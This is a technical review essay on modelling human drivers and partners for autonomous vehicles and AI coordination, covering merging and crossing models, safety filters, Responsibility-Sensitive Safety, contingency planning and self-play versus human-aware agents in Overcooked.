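The 2023 preprint *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* reports that its model collided in 29 of 990 simulated merges, and human pairs in 28 of 990. The average gap was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 metres for people. The model also reproduced people's triangular speed patterns and the differences between pairs in who did most of the adjusting. Its main failure was that a simulated driver sometimes changed plans, after which both vehicles braked and one stopped completely, which never happened with people.

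The close match is less surprising because the researchers chose ten parameters by hand and searched for two thresholds for each driver using the same merges they then tested the model on. The study shows that people could merge this way without reasoning about each other's payoffs, but it does not compare the model with a game fitted to the same data.

### Which mechanisms are needed?

A simple best-response model also leaves out the time people take to decide. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) studied drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often and took longer to respond when the gap was longer in time. An evidence-accumulation model explained these decisions as the result of noisy evidence for an action building up to a threshold.

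Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, included a process of this kind in a model of drivers and pedestrians. At each time step of length Δt, the accumulated value of an action is

new value = (1 − Δt/T) × old value + (Δt/T) × current estimate + noise

The person acts when the difference between this value and the value of carrying on unchanged reaches a set threshold. Suppose T is 0.5 seconds, the threshold is 0.5 and there is no noise. If the estimated advantage of braking jumps from 0 to 1, the person brakes after about 0.35 seconds. If it jumps only to 0.6, they brake after about 0.9 seconds. If it jumps only to 0.4, they never brake.

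Markkula and colleagues wanted to know which psychological mechanisms a model needs to reproduce five habits seen at road crossings:

- Drivers speed up to deny a pedestrian priority.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary and stop short to encourage a pedestrian to cross.
- Pedestrians start crossing before a yielding vehicle has stopped.
- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a yielding vehicle.
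- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a vehicle that is not yielding.

They added mechanisms to a basic model and tried a wide range of parameters for each version.

| Model | Habits it could reproduce |
|---|---|
| Judges payoffs half a second ahead | Early crossing and hesitation in front of a yielding vehicle |
| Also estimates the other person's intentions | In some versions, hesitation in front of a vehicle that is not yielding as well |
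| Judges long-term value and how the other will respond | All except hesitation in front of a vehicle that is not yielding |
| Also has noisy perception | All five |

Stopping short makes sense only if the driver considers the pedestrian's incentives. Braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then clears the road sooner, so the driver loses less time overall. The 2016 planner used the same kind of influence, but the risk-based merging model cannot represent it.

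Noisy perception makes pedestrians hesitate because one kind of error is worse than the other. A pedestrian who thinks a vehicle is closer than it is loses a little time, but one who thinks it is further away than it is could be hit. When both errors are equally likely, slowing down is therefore the better choice.

The researchers then compared the model with new data. In the first experiment, 60 people in a virtual-reality simulator made 7,200 decisions about crossing between vehicles. When a vehicle yielded, some people crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only models with both evidence accumulation and a method for combining noisy observations over time predicted this pattern.

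In the second experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times. The model predicted well how the initial time gap and the presence of a zebra crossing would affect who went first. The researchers had not fitted the model to these encounters, but they had excluded parameter settings that tended to leave the simulated people stuck.

The most successful model combines game-like reasoning with noisy perception and gradual decisions. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of mechanisms, including learned habits that involve no prediction of the other person, might explain the same behavior.

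### A reference driver for emergencies

Drivers have little time to negotiate in an emergency. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models what a driver does when another vehicle suddenly becomes a threat. Active inference is the neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. A collision is far from what a driver expects or prefers, so the prospect of one counts as highly surprising.

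The simulated driver works as follows:

1. **Belief updating.** It observes how large the other vehicle looks and how quickly that size is changing. It misses changes below a threshold. From these observations it estimates a range of possible positions and speeds.
2. **Prediction.** It projects these possibilities forward. At first it favors futures in which the other vehicle follows the rules, but it relaxes this assumption if the vehicle breaks one.
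3. **Surprise.** It checks how badly its current plan would turn out in those futures and adds the result to a running total. Until the total reaches a threshold, it keeps the plan and extends it.
4. **Choice of manoeuvre.** Once the total reaches the threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. This score penalises collisions, small safety margins, leaving the lane, losing speed and harsh braking or steering, and gives credit for information that reduces uncertainty.

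In one simulation, the driver was following another vehicle at 15 metres a second when that vehicle braked. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict. For conflicts with a braking vehicle ahead, they used pooled results on response times, along with real-world recordings of how hard people brake. The model responded faster when the initial gap was shorter and braked harder in more urgent cases, as people do.

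The researchers compared the model with data from a British simulator study in which an oncoming vehicle swerved into the driver's lane, with 21 or 22 human runs at each of three angles. Most people escaped when the vehicle cut sharply across the lane or only partly entered it, but most collided at the angle in between, where it headed straight for them. At that angle the model collided in 82% of runs, because it predicted that the other vehicle would return to its own lane and could not find a reliable escape in time. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, the rate fell to 52%. The model matched people's typical response times but not how their steering times varied with the angle.

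The third conflict was a stricter test because Schumann and colleagues kept the model's parameters unchanged. In a Canadian simulator study, a vehicle turned right into the participant's lane without yielding. The comparison used 26 people's first responses in each of two versions. The researchers report that the model closely reproduced the main effects in both simulator studies. But they specified by hand which traffic norm applied in each conflict, so the model did not generalise entirely by itself.

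Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. Waymo calls the model its Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. An earlier Waymo model focused on when a person would react, whereas ReD also models the choice of manoeuvre.

ReD is meant to represent a "careful, competent" driver in a conflict, so it doesn't cover every driver on the road. An autonomous car that used ReD to predict a drunk or texting driver would overestimate how well that driver responds. The model also assumes that the other vehicle will not react to the driver. That may be reasonable in the last few seconds before a crash, but it makes this version unsuitable for predicting how two people negotiate a merge.

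### Structured models and learned predictors

All of these models include a theory of how people decide. A neural network can instead learn people's responses directly from data. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a simulated three-lane road. Trucks blocked the middle and right lanes ahead of the autonomous car, so its best option was to merge left in front of a driver who would make room.

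The structured method used the same kind of driver model as the 2016 planner, so it had to learn only the weights of the driver's reward. The alternative was a three-layer network that predicted the driver's actions from both vehicles' recent movements and the car's plan.

| Data available | Structured model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the driver reacting to another vehicle | Learned from the fewest examples | Did not appear to improve |
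| New data from the car's own driving | Not needed | Did not appear to improve |
| New data plus examples of ideal merges | Not needed | Improved, but needed more data than the structured model |

These results come from a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the structured model assumed. They show that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. A network trained without examples of the car pushing in has little basis for predicting that a driver would make room, so its forecasts can become self-fulfilling, as the pipeline's can.

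Prediction errors can also build up, because each one may lead the car into situations that are less like the training data. The total error can grow with the square of the planning horizon.

Learned predictors have since become much larger. Rahmani and colleagues report that methods such as imitation learning and world models, which learn to simulate how a traffic scene develops, are now widely used in simulation and increasingly in vehicles on the road. Large sets of recorded traffic contain many merges between people, which weakens one argument for structured models. Swamy and colleagues had suggested that such recordings might replace their examples of ideal merges wherever a good planner would act as people do.

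More data of the same kind doesn't solve every problem. Schumann and colleagues point out that ordinary driving data contain too few near-crashes for a network to learn how people avoid them. Markkula and colleagues warn that training a network to minimise its average distance from recorded paths does not guarantee that it will interact as people do.

Rahmani and colleagues also list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements for traffic simulation, meaning that a model should still predict correctly when the car does something it didn't do in the recording. Suppose drivers push into a lane only after someone in it has started to slow down. The recordings would then show that pushing in nearly always works, but would contain no examples of a car pushing in when nobody was making room.

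Large predictors have narrowed the case for structured models to rare events and actions that people seldom take. The two approaches can also be combined. The survey by Rahmani and colleagues includes a category for networks that incorporate theories of attention, risk and decision-making, and the BIBeR planner applies a game model to paths that a neural network generates.

### Can a false model still be useful?

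Defenders of game models can reply that a planner's predictions only need to lead to the right action. Sadigh made a similar argument for the leader-follower model. In the merge game, for example, the car should commit to going whenever the driver's β is above about 0.135. If the car assumes β = 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, its estimate of the probability that the driver won't yield is about 25 times too high, but it still correctly commits to going.

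Swamy and colleagues found some support for this argument. When they changed the simulated driver so that the structured model's assumptions were wrong, the model often still led to good plans. It also transferred better than the neural network to drivers who behaved differently from those in training. Its success came partly from errors that happened to work well with a planner that looked only a short way ahead and kept replanning, not from better predictions of people.

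The task also affects whether a wrong prediction leads to a wrong plan. In an earlier version of the study, the car approached a driver from behind and tried to get them to move over. Most wrong predictions still had the driver moving out of the way, so they led to the correct plan. Because this task could not separate good models from bad ones, the researchers replaced it with the merge.

This defence applies to planning, where the car can correct some errors as it drives. It is much weaker when engineers use the same model to simulate traffic for safety tests. If the simulated drivers make room more readily than real people, a car that pushes in too aggressively can pass the test.

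## What does a wrong model of the person cost, and how can a planner guard against it?

A wrong model of the driver does harm when it changes what the car does. If the car and driver choose at the same time in the merge game, the car should go only if q, the probability that the driver goes, is below 3/14, or about 21%. If the car estimates q at 5% but the true value is 40%, it goes, with a predicted average payoff of 2.35. Its actual average payoff is −2.2, while yielding would have averaged 0.4.

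A crash payoff of −10 is mild. If the payoff is −100 for both sides, going is better only when q is below 3/104, about 2.9%, and overestimating q has very different consequences from underestimating it.

| Car's estimate of q | True q | What the car does | Loss compared with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Goes | 7.4 |
| 10% | 1% | Yields | 2.0 |

Yielding wrongly loses at most 3 points, while going wrongly can lose up to 101. That is a good reason for designers to lean towards caution, but the small losses add up over many merges. Suppose nine drivers in ten have a 1% chance of going, the tenth has a 10% chance, and the car can't tell them apart. A car that always yields, to be safe from the tenth driver, scores about 1 point less per merge than a car that always goes. A car that could recognise the tenth driver and yield only then would score about 0.7 points more per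 merge than the car that always goes.

### Which prediction errors matter?

Engineers often score a forecast by its average distance from the path the person took. This measure weights an error about a driver far behind the car the same as an equal error about the driver beside it. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) instead scores forecasts by regret, which is how much better the car could have done, in hindsight, with a different plan. The scenes with the worst average distance overlapped by only 35% with the scenes that the regret measures picked out.

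*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows the same thing in a toy navigation task. The researchers added noise to a variable that the simulated agent needed to choose the right goal. The agent ended up in a hazard in 35 of 240 runs and ran out of time in 8 more, but the model's total error did not reflect these failures. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models of people used to train robots in highway driving and object handover, where a robot does not necessarily learn best from a realistic model.

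Regret has its own drawback because it depends on the planner. A forecasting error that is harmless with a cautious planner may cause a crash with a less cautious one, so engineers have to measure regret again whenever they change the planner.

### When do small errors stay small?

Errors can also enter earlier, when the car uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a driver's reward function. The method usually assumes that people are noisily rational, but real people depart from that systematically. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much an error in the human model distorts the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true behavior, which is zero when the two match exactly.

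They first show that for any recording of actions on a continuous scale and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a hypothetical person who stays within that limit of the assumed model but whose reward is inferred badly. The squared error between that person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities only in a tiny interval around each recorded action. Suppose a recording shows a driver accelerating at 1.37 metres per second squared. Drivers with one reward function might choose almost exactly 1.37 unusually often. This hardly changes their overall behavior, but it makes them by far the most likely source of the recording.

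Real drivers are unlikely to have habits that fit the recordings so neatly. Hong and colleagues prove a much better result for people whose behavior changes smoothly with their reward. Their condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if increasing a reward has made an action less likely, increasing it further never makes that action likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under this condition,

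expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strongly behavior depends on the reward. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error. If people with quite different rewards behave almost alike, c is small and the limit is too loose to be useful.

The experiments fit this result, since smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control over their movements on a grid or cared too much about immediate rewards, and people who misjudged engine power in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft.

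Ten real people played Lunar Lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to copy their play and mixed it, in increasing proportions, into a human model that had assumed near-perfect play. As the copied policy's share grew, the researchers could more accurately infer the position of the landing pad, which was the unknown part of the reward.

This evidence is encouraging, but the problem was fairly easy because it had only one unknown number and nobody was reacting to a robot. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single reward function, which sets aside the identifiability problem that can make an inattentive driver look like a noisy one. Even a nearly correct reward can lead to a bad decision. With a crash payoff of −100, changing the estimate of q from 2% to 4% changes the car's choice.

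*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows how much damage a large error can do. It compared inference that assumes the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself can make an error this large if it expects people to act as the copies do.

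### Lowering confidence after a surprise

A planner can at least detect that its human model is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this by treating the β of the noisy rationality formula as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person with a goal the robot doesn't know about looks just like a person who acts at random. Their method repeats four steps:

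1. The robot observes the person's latest movement and calculates how probable it was under each of about ten values of β.
2. It updates the probability of each value with Bayes' rule. An unexpected movement favors low values.
3. It forecasts the person's position using all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Low values spread the forecast over a wider area.
4. The planner rejects any path that at some moment has more than a 1% chance of collision.

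Between observations, the robot moves its belief slightly back towards an even spread, so that old evidence fades and confidence can recover.

In the merge game, this can change the decision after a single observation. Suppose the crash payoff is −10 again and the car can commit first. The car assigns a 90% probability to β = 0.2 and 10% to β = 0.02, which stands for a driver whom the model barely explains. These drivers fail to yield about 10% and 45% of the time, so the overall risk is 13% and the car should go. Now suppose the car first nudges forward, which presents the driver with the same choice, and the driver doesn't yield. The probability of β = 0.02 rises to 33% and the risk to 21%, so the car should yield.

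Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed low and high values of β. When the model was correct, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include, the adaptive drone generally stayed further from them than the drones with fixed values did, and it arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, the distances were similar but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, though the team also flew a real one around a person.

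The protection has gaps. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so a path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments would pass, even though its total risk could be close to 9%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to correct this. The list of β values must also include some low enough to cover inattentive drivers. If the crash payoff is −100, even β = 0.02 implies that the driver fails to yield only about 12% of the time.

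Earlier methods were also slow. They calculated every position a person might reach, so demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces this calculation with many simulated walkers, each with a randomly drawn goal and β, and moves them in parallel on a graphics processor. The forecast updates 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than on an ordinary processor, and a real robot used it to move among several people. The method still needs a list of places where people might be going.

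A planner can track its uncertainty within a model and still fail to account for the possibility that the model is wrong. In work by Wang and colleagues, a car relaxes its safety margin as its estimate of the driver becomes more precise. They prove that probing reduces driving performance by at most λ × (1 − clarity), plus any error left by the optimiser, where λ is the weight on gaining information. The analysis assumes that the driver's character stays fixed, and the guarantee on overall performance also requires the estimate to be as accurate as its variance implies. In their filter, the variance can fall or stay level but never rise, even after the driver does something that doesn't fit the model. If the model is wrong, the car could therefore reduce its safety margin when it should increase it.

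### Overriding the planner in the worst case

Instead of estimating how people will behave, a safety system can ask what they could possibly do. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the person tries to cause a collision and the car tries to avoid one. The calculation runs backwards:

1. Mark every situation in which the two are already colliding as unsafe.
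2. Step back in time. Mark a situation as unsafe if, whatever the car does, some human action leads to a situation already marked.
3. Repeat this for the whole planning horizon, typically a few seconds.
4. While driving, leave the planner in control until the car reaches the edge of the unsafe set, then switch to the action that best avoids a collision.

A safety filter checks a planner's actions as the last step before the system carries them out. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies one to motor racing, points out that the filter only has to block actions that would compromise future safety, so the rest of the planner's behavior does not change.

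The filter causes a lot of unnecessary braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and can't swerve. It needs 2 seconds to stop. Somebody running at 4 metres a second covers 8 metres in that time, so a person standing 8 metres to the side could be in front of the car before it has stopped. Many people on a city pavement are closer than that. On a merge, the filter keeps the car from moving in front of a driver who is willing to let it in, for the same reason.

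*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines the worst-case calculation with an estimate of confidence, β. The car considers two leader-follower games, in which the driver either leads or follows, and uses the driver's recent movements to update the probability of each role together with β. It then discards any future path the driver has a probability below 0.001 of taking, and the filter protects only against the range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. If neither game fits the driver's behavior, β falls, all paths become about equally likely, and the filter returns to protecting against the full worst case.

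They simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver in a roundabout and on a highway. The table gives the override rate, which measures how often the filter took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: full worst case | Roundabout: adaptive | Highway: full worst case | Highway: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
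| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision, but 20 runs without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

Two further tests show why the method needs both the confidence estimate and the game model. Without the confidence estimate, the car relied fully on the game model and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. An earlier simulated merge ended in a collision for a similar reason, because the planner assumed the driver would make room. With the confidence estimate but no game model, a driver who braked to let the car in looked irrational, so the filter took over about as often as when it guarded against the full worst case.

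Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters from recorded traffic. The adaptive filter flagged fewer of them as unsafe than one that assumed the full worst case, but human drivers still crossed its limits. Even a filter given the range of each driver's actual movements in advance was more cautious than the human drivers.

Exact reachability also takes a lot of computation. It has traditionally been impractical with more than five continuous variables, about the number needed to model two vehicles. *DualShield* (2026) avoids some of the delay by computing the unsafe set in advance, relative to the car's own position, so a planner can look it up in many situations.

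### Agreeing on what others may do

Human drivers don't prepare for everything that is physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that its neighbors won't hit it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has a more modest goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash. They developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas based on five rules:

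- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way.
- Take care where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe distance between two vehicles travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the rear vehicle's speed, v_f is the front vehicle's speed, and ρ is the response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a during the response time and must then brake at a rate of at least b. The front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

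Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 10 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 45, or about 66 metres. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 66 m |
| Vehicle in front brakes by at most 8 | 55 m |
| No limit on how hard the vehicle in front brakes | 111 m |
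| Vehicle behind brakes by at least 8 | 30 m |
| Response takes 0.1 seconds longer | 71 m |

The last row matters when a computer outside the vehicle does some of the driving, because communicating with it takes time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to that case.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the vehicle ahead if it starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe. The car can check each neighboring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the no-collision result for movement along the lane.

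The proof holds only while others stay within the assumed limits. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 10, the 66-metre gap is 7.5 metres too short in the worst case. A higher B protects against this but makes the car leave a longer gap. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version closer to the physical limits when searching for difficult test cases.

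Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were aware of the freezing problem. They reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. But RSS doesn't solve the problem of merging into dense traffic. At 5 metres a second, the same assumptions give a safe distance of 5.1 metres, which is longer than many of the gaps. The car would still have to get a driver to make room, and RSS contains no method for that.

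Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limits. IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, did part of this work in IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that lists the assumptions a safety model must at least consider about other road users. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For example, when the car follows another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes maximum speed and response time.

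Choosing the numbers is harder. A German regulation allows a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake by no more than 10 metres per second squared, the value of B used above. For pedestrians, IEEE's review of published research found maximum speeds of 1.8 metres per second for walking, 4 for jogging and 12.4 for running. For the earlier car that needs 2 seconds to stop, these speeds would give a danger zone of 3.6, 8 or nearly 25 metres.

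IEEE has since published IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and checking such values. An amendment, 2846a, which IEEE (2026) lists as a May 2026 publication, adds lane changes and more types of road user. The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators attend occasionally as observers, so the firms whose cars depend on these assumptions have a large say in them. The group states that the standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception, and that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

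### Counting on what the car will learn

Contingency games let a car be less cautious now because it should have more information by the time its plan branches. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates passive planners, which take predictions of other people as given, from active ones, which model how people respond to the car. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents an early example of dual control for robots that work around people.

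Recent work has concentrated on when the plan branches. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the last moment when the car can still choose between its options and delays the decision until then. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) has the plan branch more than once, because the intentions of several people may become clear at different times. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to generate many possible futures after each shared opening and picks a plan that works across them.

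All of these planners are vulnerable if the person's intention is still unclear when the branches separate. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by including the car's beliefs in the worst-case calculation. Each situation is described by everyone's positions and speeds, plus the probability the car gives to each type of person. The imagined opponent still tries to cause a collision and may hide its type to do so, but it can't act like a type whose probability the car currently puts below a threshold ε. To behave like a fast Segway rider, for example, it must first have moved in a way that made that type plausible, which gives the car time to react.

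In the smallest test, someone crossing the road was either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Hu and colleagues ran each planner 1,000 times with people who acted only like types that met a 20% likelihood threshold, and 1,000 times with people who could act like types as unlikely as 5%. A run failed if the car hit the person or left the road.

| Planner | Assumption holds: failures / average time | Assumption broken: failures / average time |
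|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% / 4.5 s | 16.4% / 4.5 s |
| Contingency plan, ignores unlikely types | 3.1% / 5.2 s | 3.7% / 5.1 s |
| Full worst case, no learning | 0% / 6.3 s | 0% / 6.3 s |
| Worst case with learning | 0% / 4.7 s | 3.3% / 4.8 s |

Planning for future learning cut the time by about a quarter, with no failures, when the assumption held. When people broke it, the planner failed almost as often as the ordinary contingency plan, and only planning for the full worst case remained safe. Lowering ε gives more protection, but setting it to zero brings back full worst-case planning and its longer waits.

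The threshold therefore has to reflect how often the car's predictions rule out something that then happens. Hu and colleagues suggest measuring this rate on a large dataset. They also extended the method to problems with about 200 variables, including one that uses a neural network to predict traffic. Problems of that size are too large to solve exactly, so they trained the car against a simulated adversary, which only approximates the safe set.

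## Can an AI that practised only with other AIs work with people?

Training a car against a simulated adversary can make it safer, but the adversary is not meant to behave like a person. In self-play, an agent learns by acting alongside copies of itself, which improve as it does. This method doesn't use a model of people either. It has produced programs that beat human professionals at Go and at Dota, a team battle game. A car could practise merging this way, with copies of itself in the other lanes.

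Carroll, Shah and colleagues argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that such programs could manage without practising with people because the games were competitive. They compare two small games in which the AI first chooses left or right, and then the person chooses too.

| Game | AI's move | AI's reward if the person plays perfectly | AI's reward if the person makes a mistake |
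|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Right | 3 | 7 |
| Common-payoff | Left | 8 | 1 |

The competitive game is zero-sum, so the AI picks the move with the best worst case. If a is the AI's move, h the person's and R the AI's reward, it expects

v = max over a of [min over h of R(a, h)]

This is already the lowest reward that the AI's chosen move can bring, so a mistake by the person can never reduce it. In the common-payoff game, the AI expects the person to help:

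v = max over a of [max over h of R(a, h)]

This is the highest reward available, so a mistake can never increase it. Suppose the AI could have gone right for a guaranteed 5. Going left would be better only if the person errs less than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). An agent that has practised only with skilled copies of itself has never encountered such errors, so it would go left with anyone.

Coordination can also fail when both sides play well, because copies of one agent share conventions that nobody else knows. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this convention.

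Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a guessing game to illustrate the problem. One agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons. A second agent, Bob, sees which button she pressed and either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the number after each one.

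A pair trained together agrees on a code and can score 16. There are 24 possible codes, so a Bob from another training run will on average read only one button in four correctly and score −8. A more flexible Bob could pass the first time it saw each button and remember the number. After three buttons it could work out the fourth, so it would score at least 13 whichever code Alice used. This is zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practising together first.

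### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and they have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. The researchers used five kitchens:

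| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get round a loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | The best strategy, passing onions over the counter, isn't obvious |

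The researchers recruited people online and recorded them playing in pairs. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 recordings for each kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They split each kitchen's recordings into two sets and trained a model of a human player on each set using behavior cloning, which teaches a model to copy recorded actions. One model was the AI's training partner, and the other was a human proxy that stood in for people in the tests.

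One agent learned by self-play. Another trained in a population of three, in which altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. A third, the human-aware agent, learned to score as highly as possible alongside the cloned model. In four of the kitchens, it started with self-play and gradually moved to training with the cloned model, because otherwise it tended to let the model do the cooking.

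The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to do even as well as the cloned model did with the same partner. The human-aware agent did much better. The proxy's clumsiness explained only part of the drop in performance, since an agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher with it than the self-play agent did.

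The researchers also tested planners, but only in two kitchens because planning took so much computation. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both players, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did even better with a copy of itself than the self-play agent had, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy, partly because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible. The score improved when the planner had an exact model of the proxy. But using the cloned model, which was similar to the proxy but not identical, could be much worse than using no human model at all, because the players got stuck in loops for the rest of the game.

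The test itself partly caused those loops. To keep the computation manageable, Carroll and colleagues made every player in the planning experiments choose its actions without randomness, so a pair that got stuck stayed stuck. People would probably have tried something else. The result still shows that a planner can depend heavily on small details of its human model.

### Smaller gains with real people

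In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learned agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people playing with it also scored significantly more than pairs of people had.

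This analysis excludes games in which people ignored the task and tested the AI, for instance by getting in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Many people were curious about what would make the AI fail, like the passers-by who harassed the robot in the Caltech cafeteria.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage was smaller than in simulation because people adapt and the proxy can't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the delivery point even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, it usually expected everyone to go in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended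 to adapt to the person when choosing a route for onions.

The cloned model was also a very poor match for people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the human-aware agent had no clear lead.

Another possible explanation for the human-aware agent's success is that it met more varied situations, because the cloned model acted more erratically than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely because the population agent should also have met more variety, yet it had the same problems as the self-play agent. But a population of three similar agents is a weak test of this explanation. If variety is what matters, it might be possible to train a good partner without recording any human play.

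### More varied partners, without human data

Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues proposed Other-Play in 2020 to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. Suppose two agents each press one of five buttons and score only if they choose the same one. Four identical green buttons are worth 10 points each and a red one is worth 8. Agents trained together settle on a particular green button, but agents from separate runs choose the same one only a quarter of the time, so they average 2.5 points. Other-Play shuffles the green buttons for one agent relative to the other during training, so favoring a particular green button no longer helps. Both agents learn to press the red button and score 8.

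This works when the options are interchangeable. It doesn't prepare an agent for a partner who is slow or unskilled.

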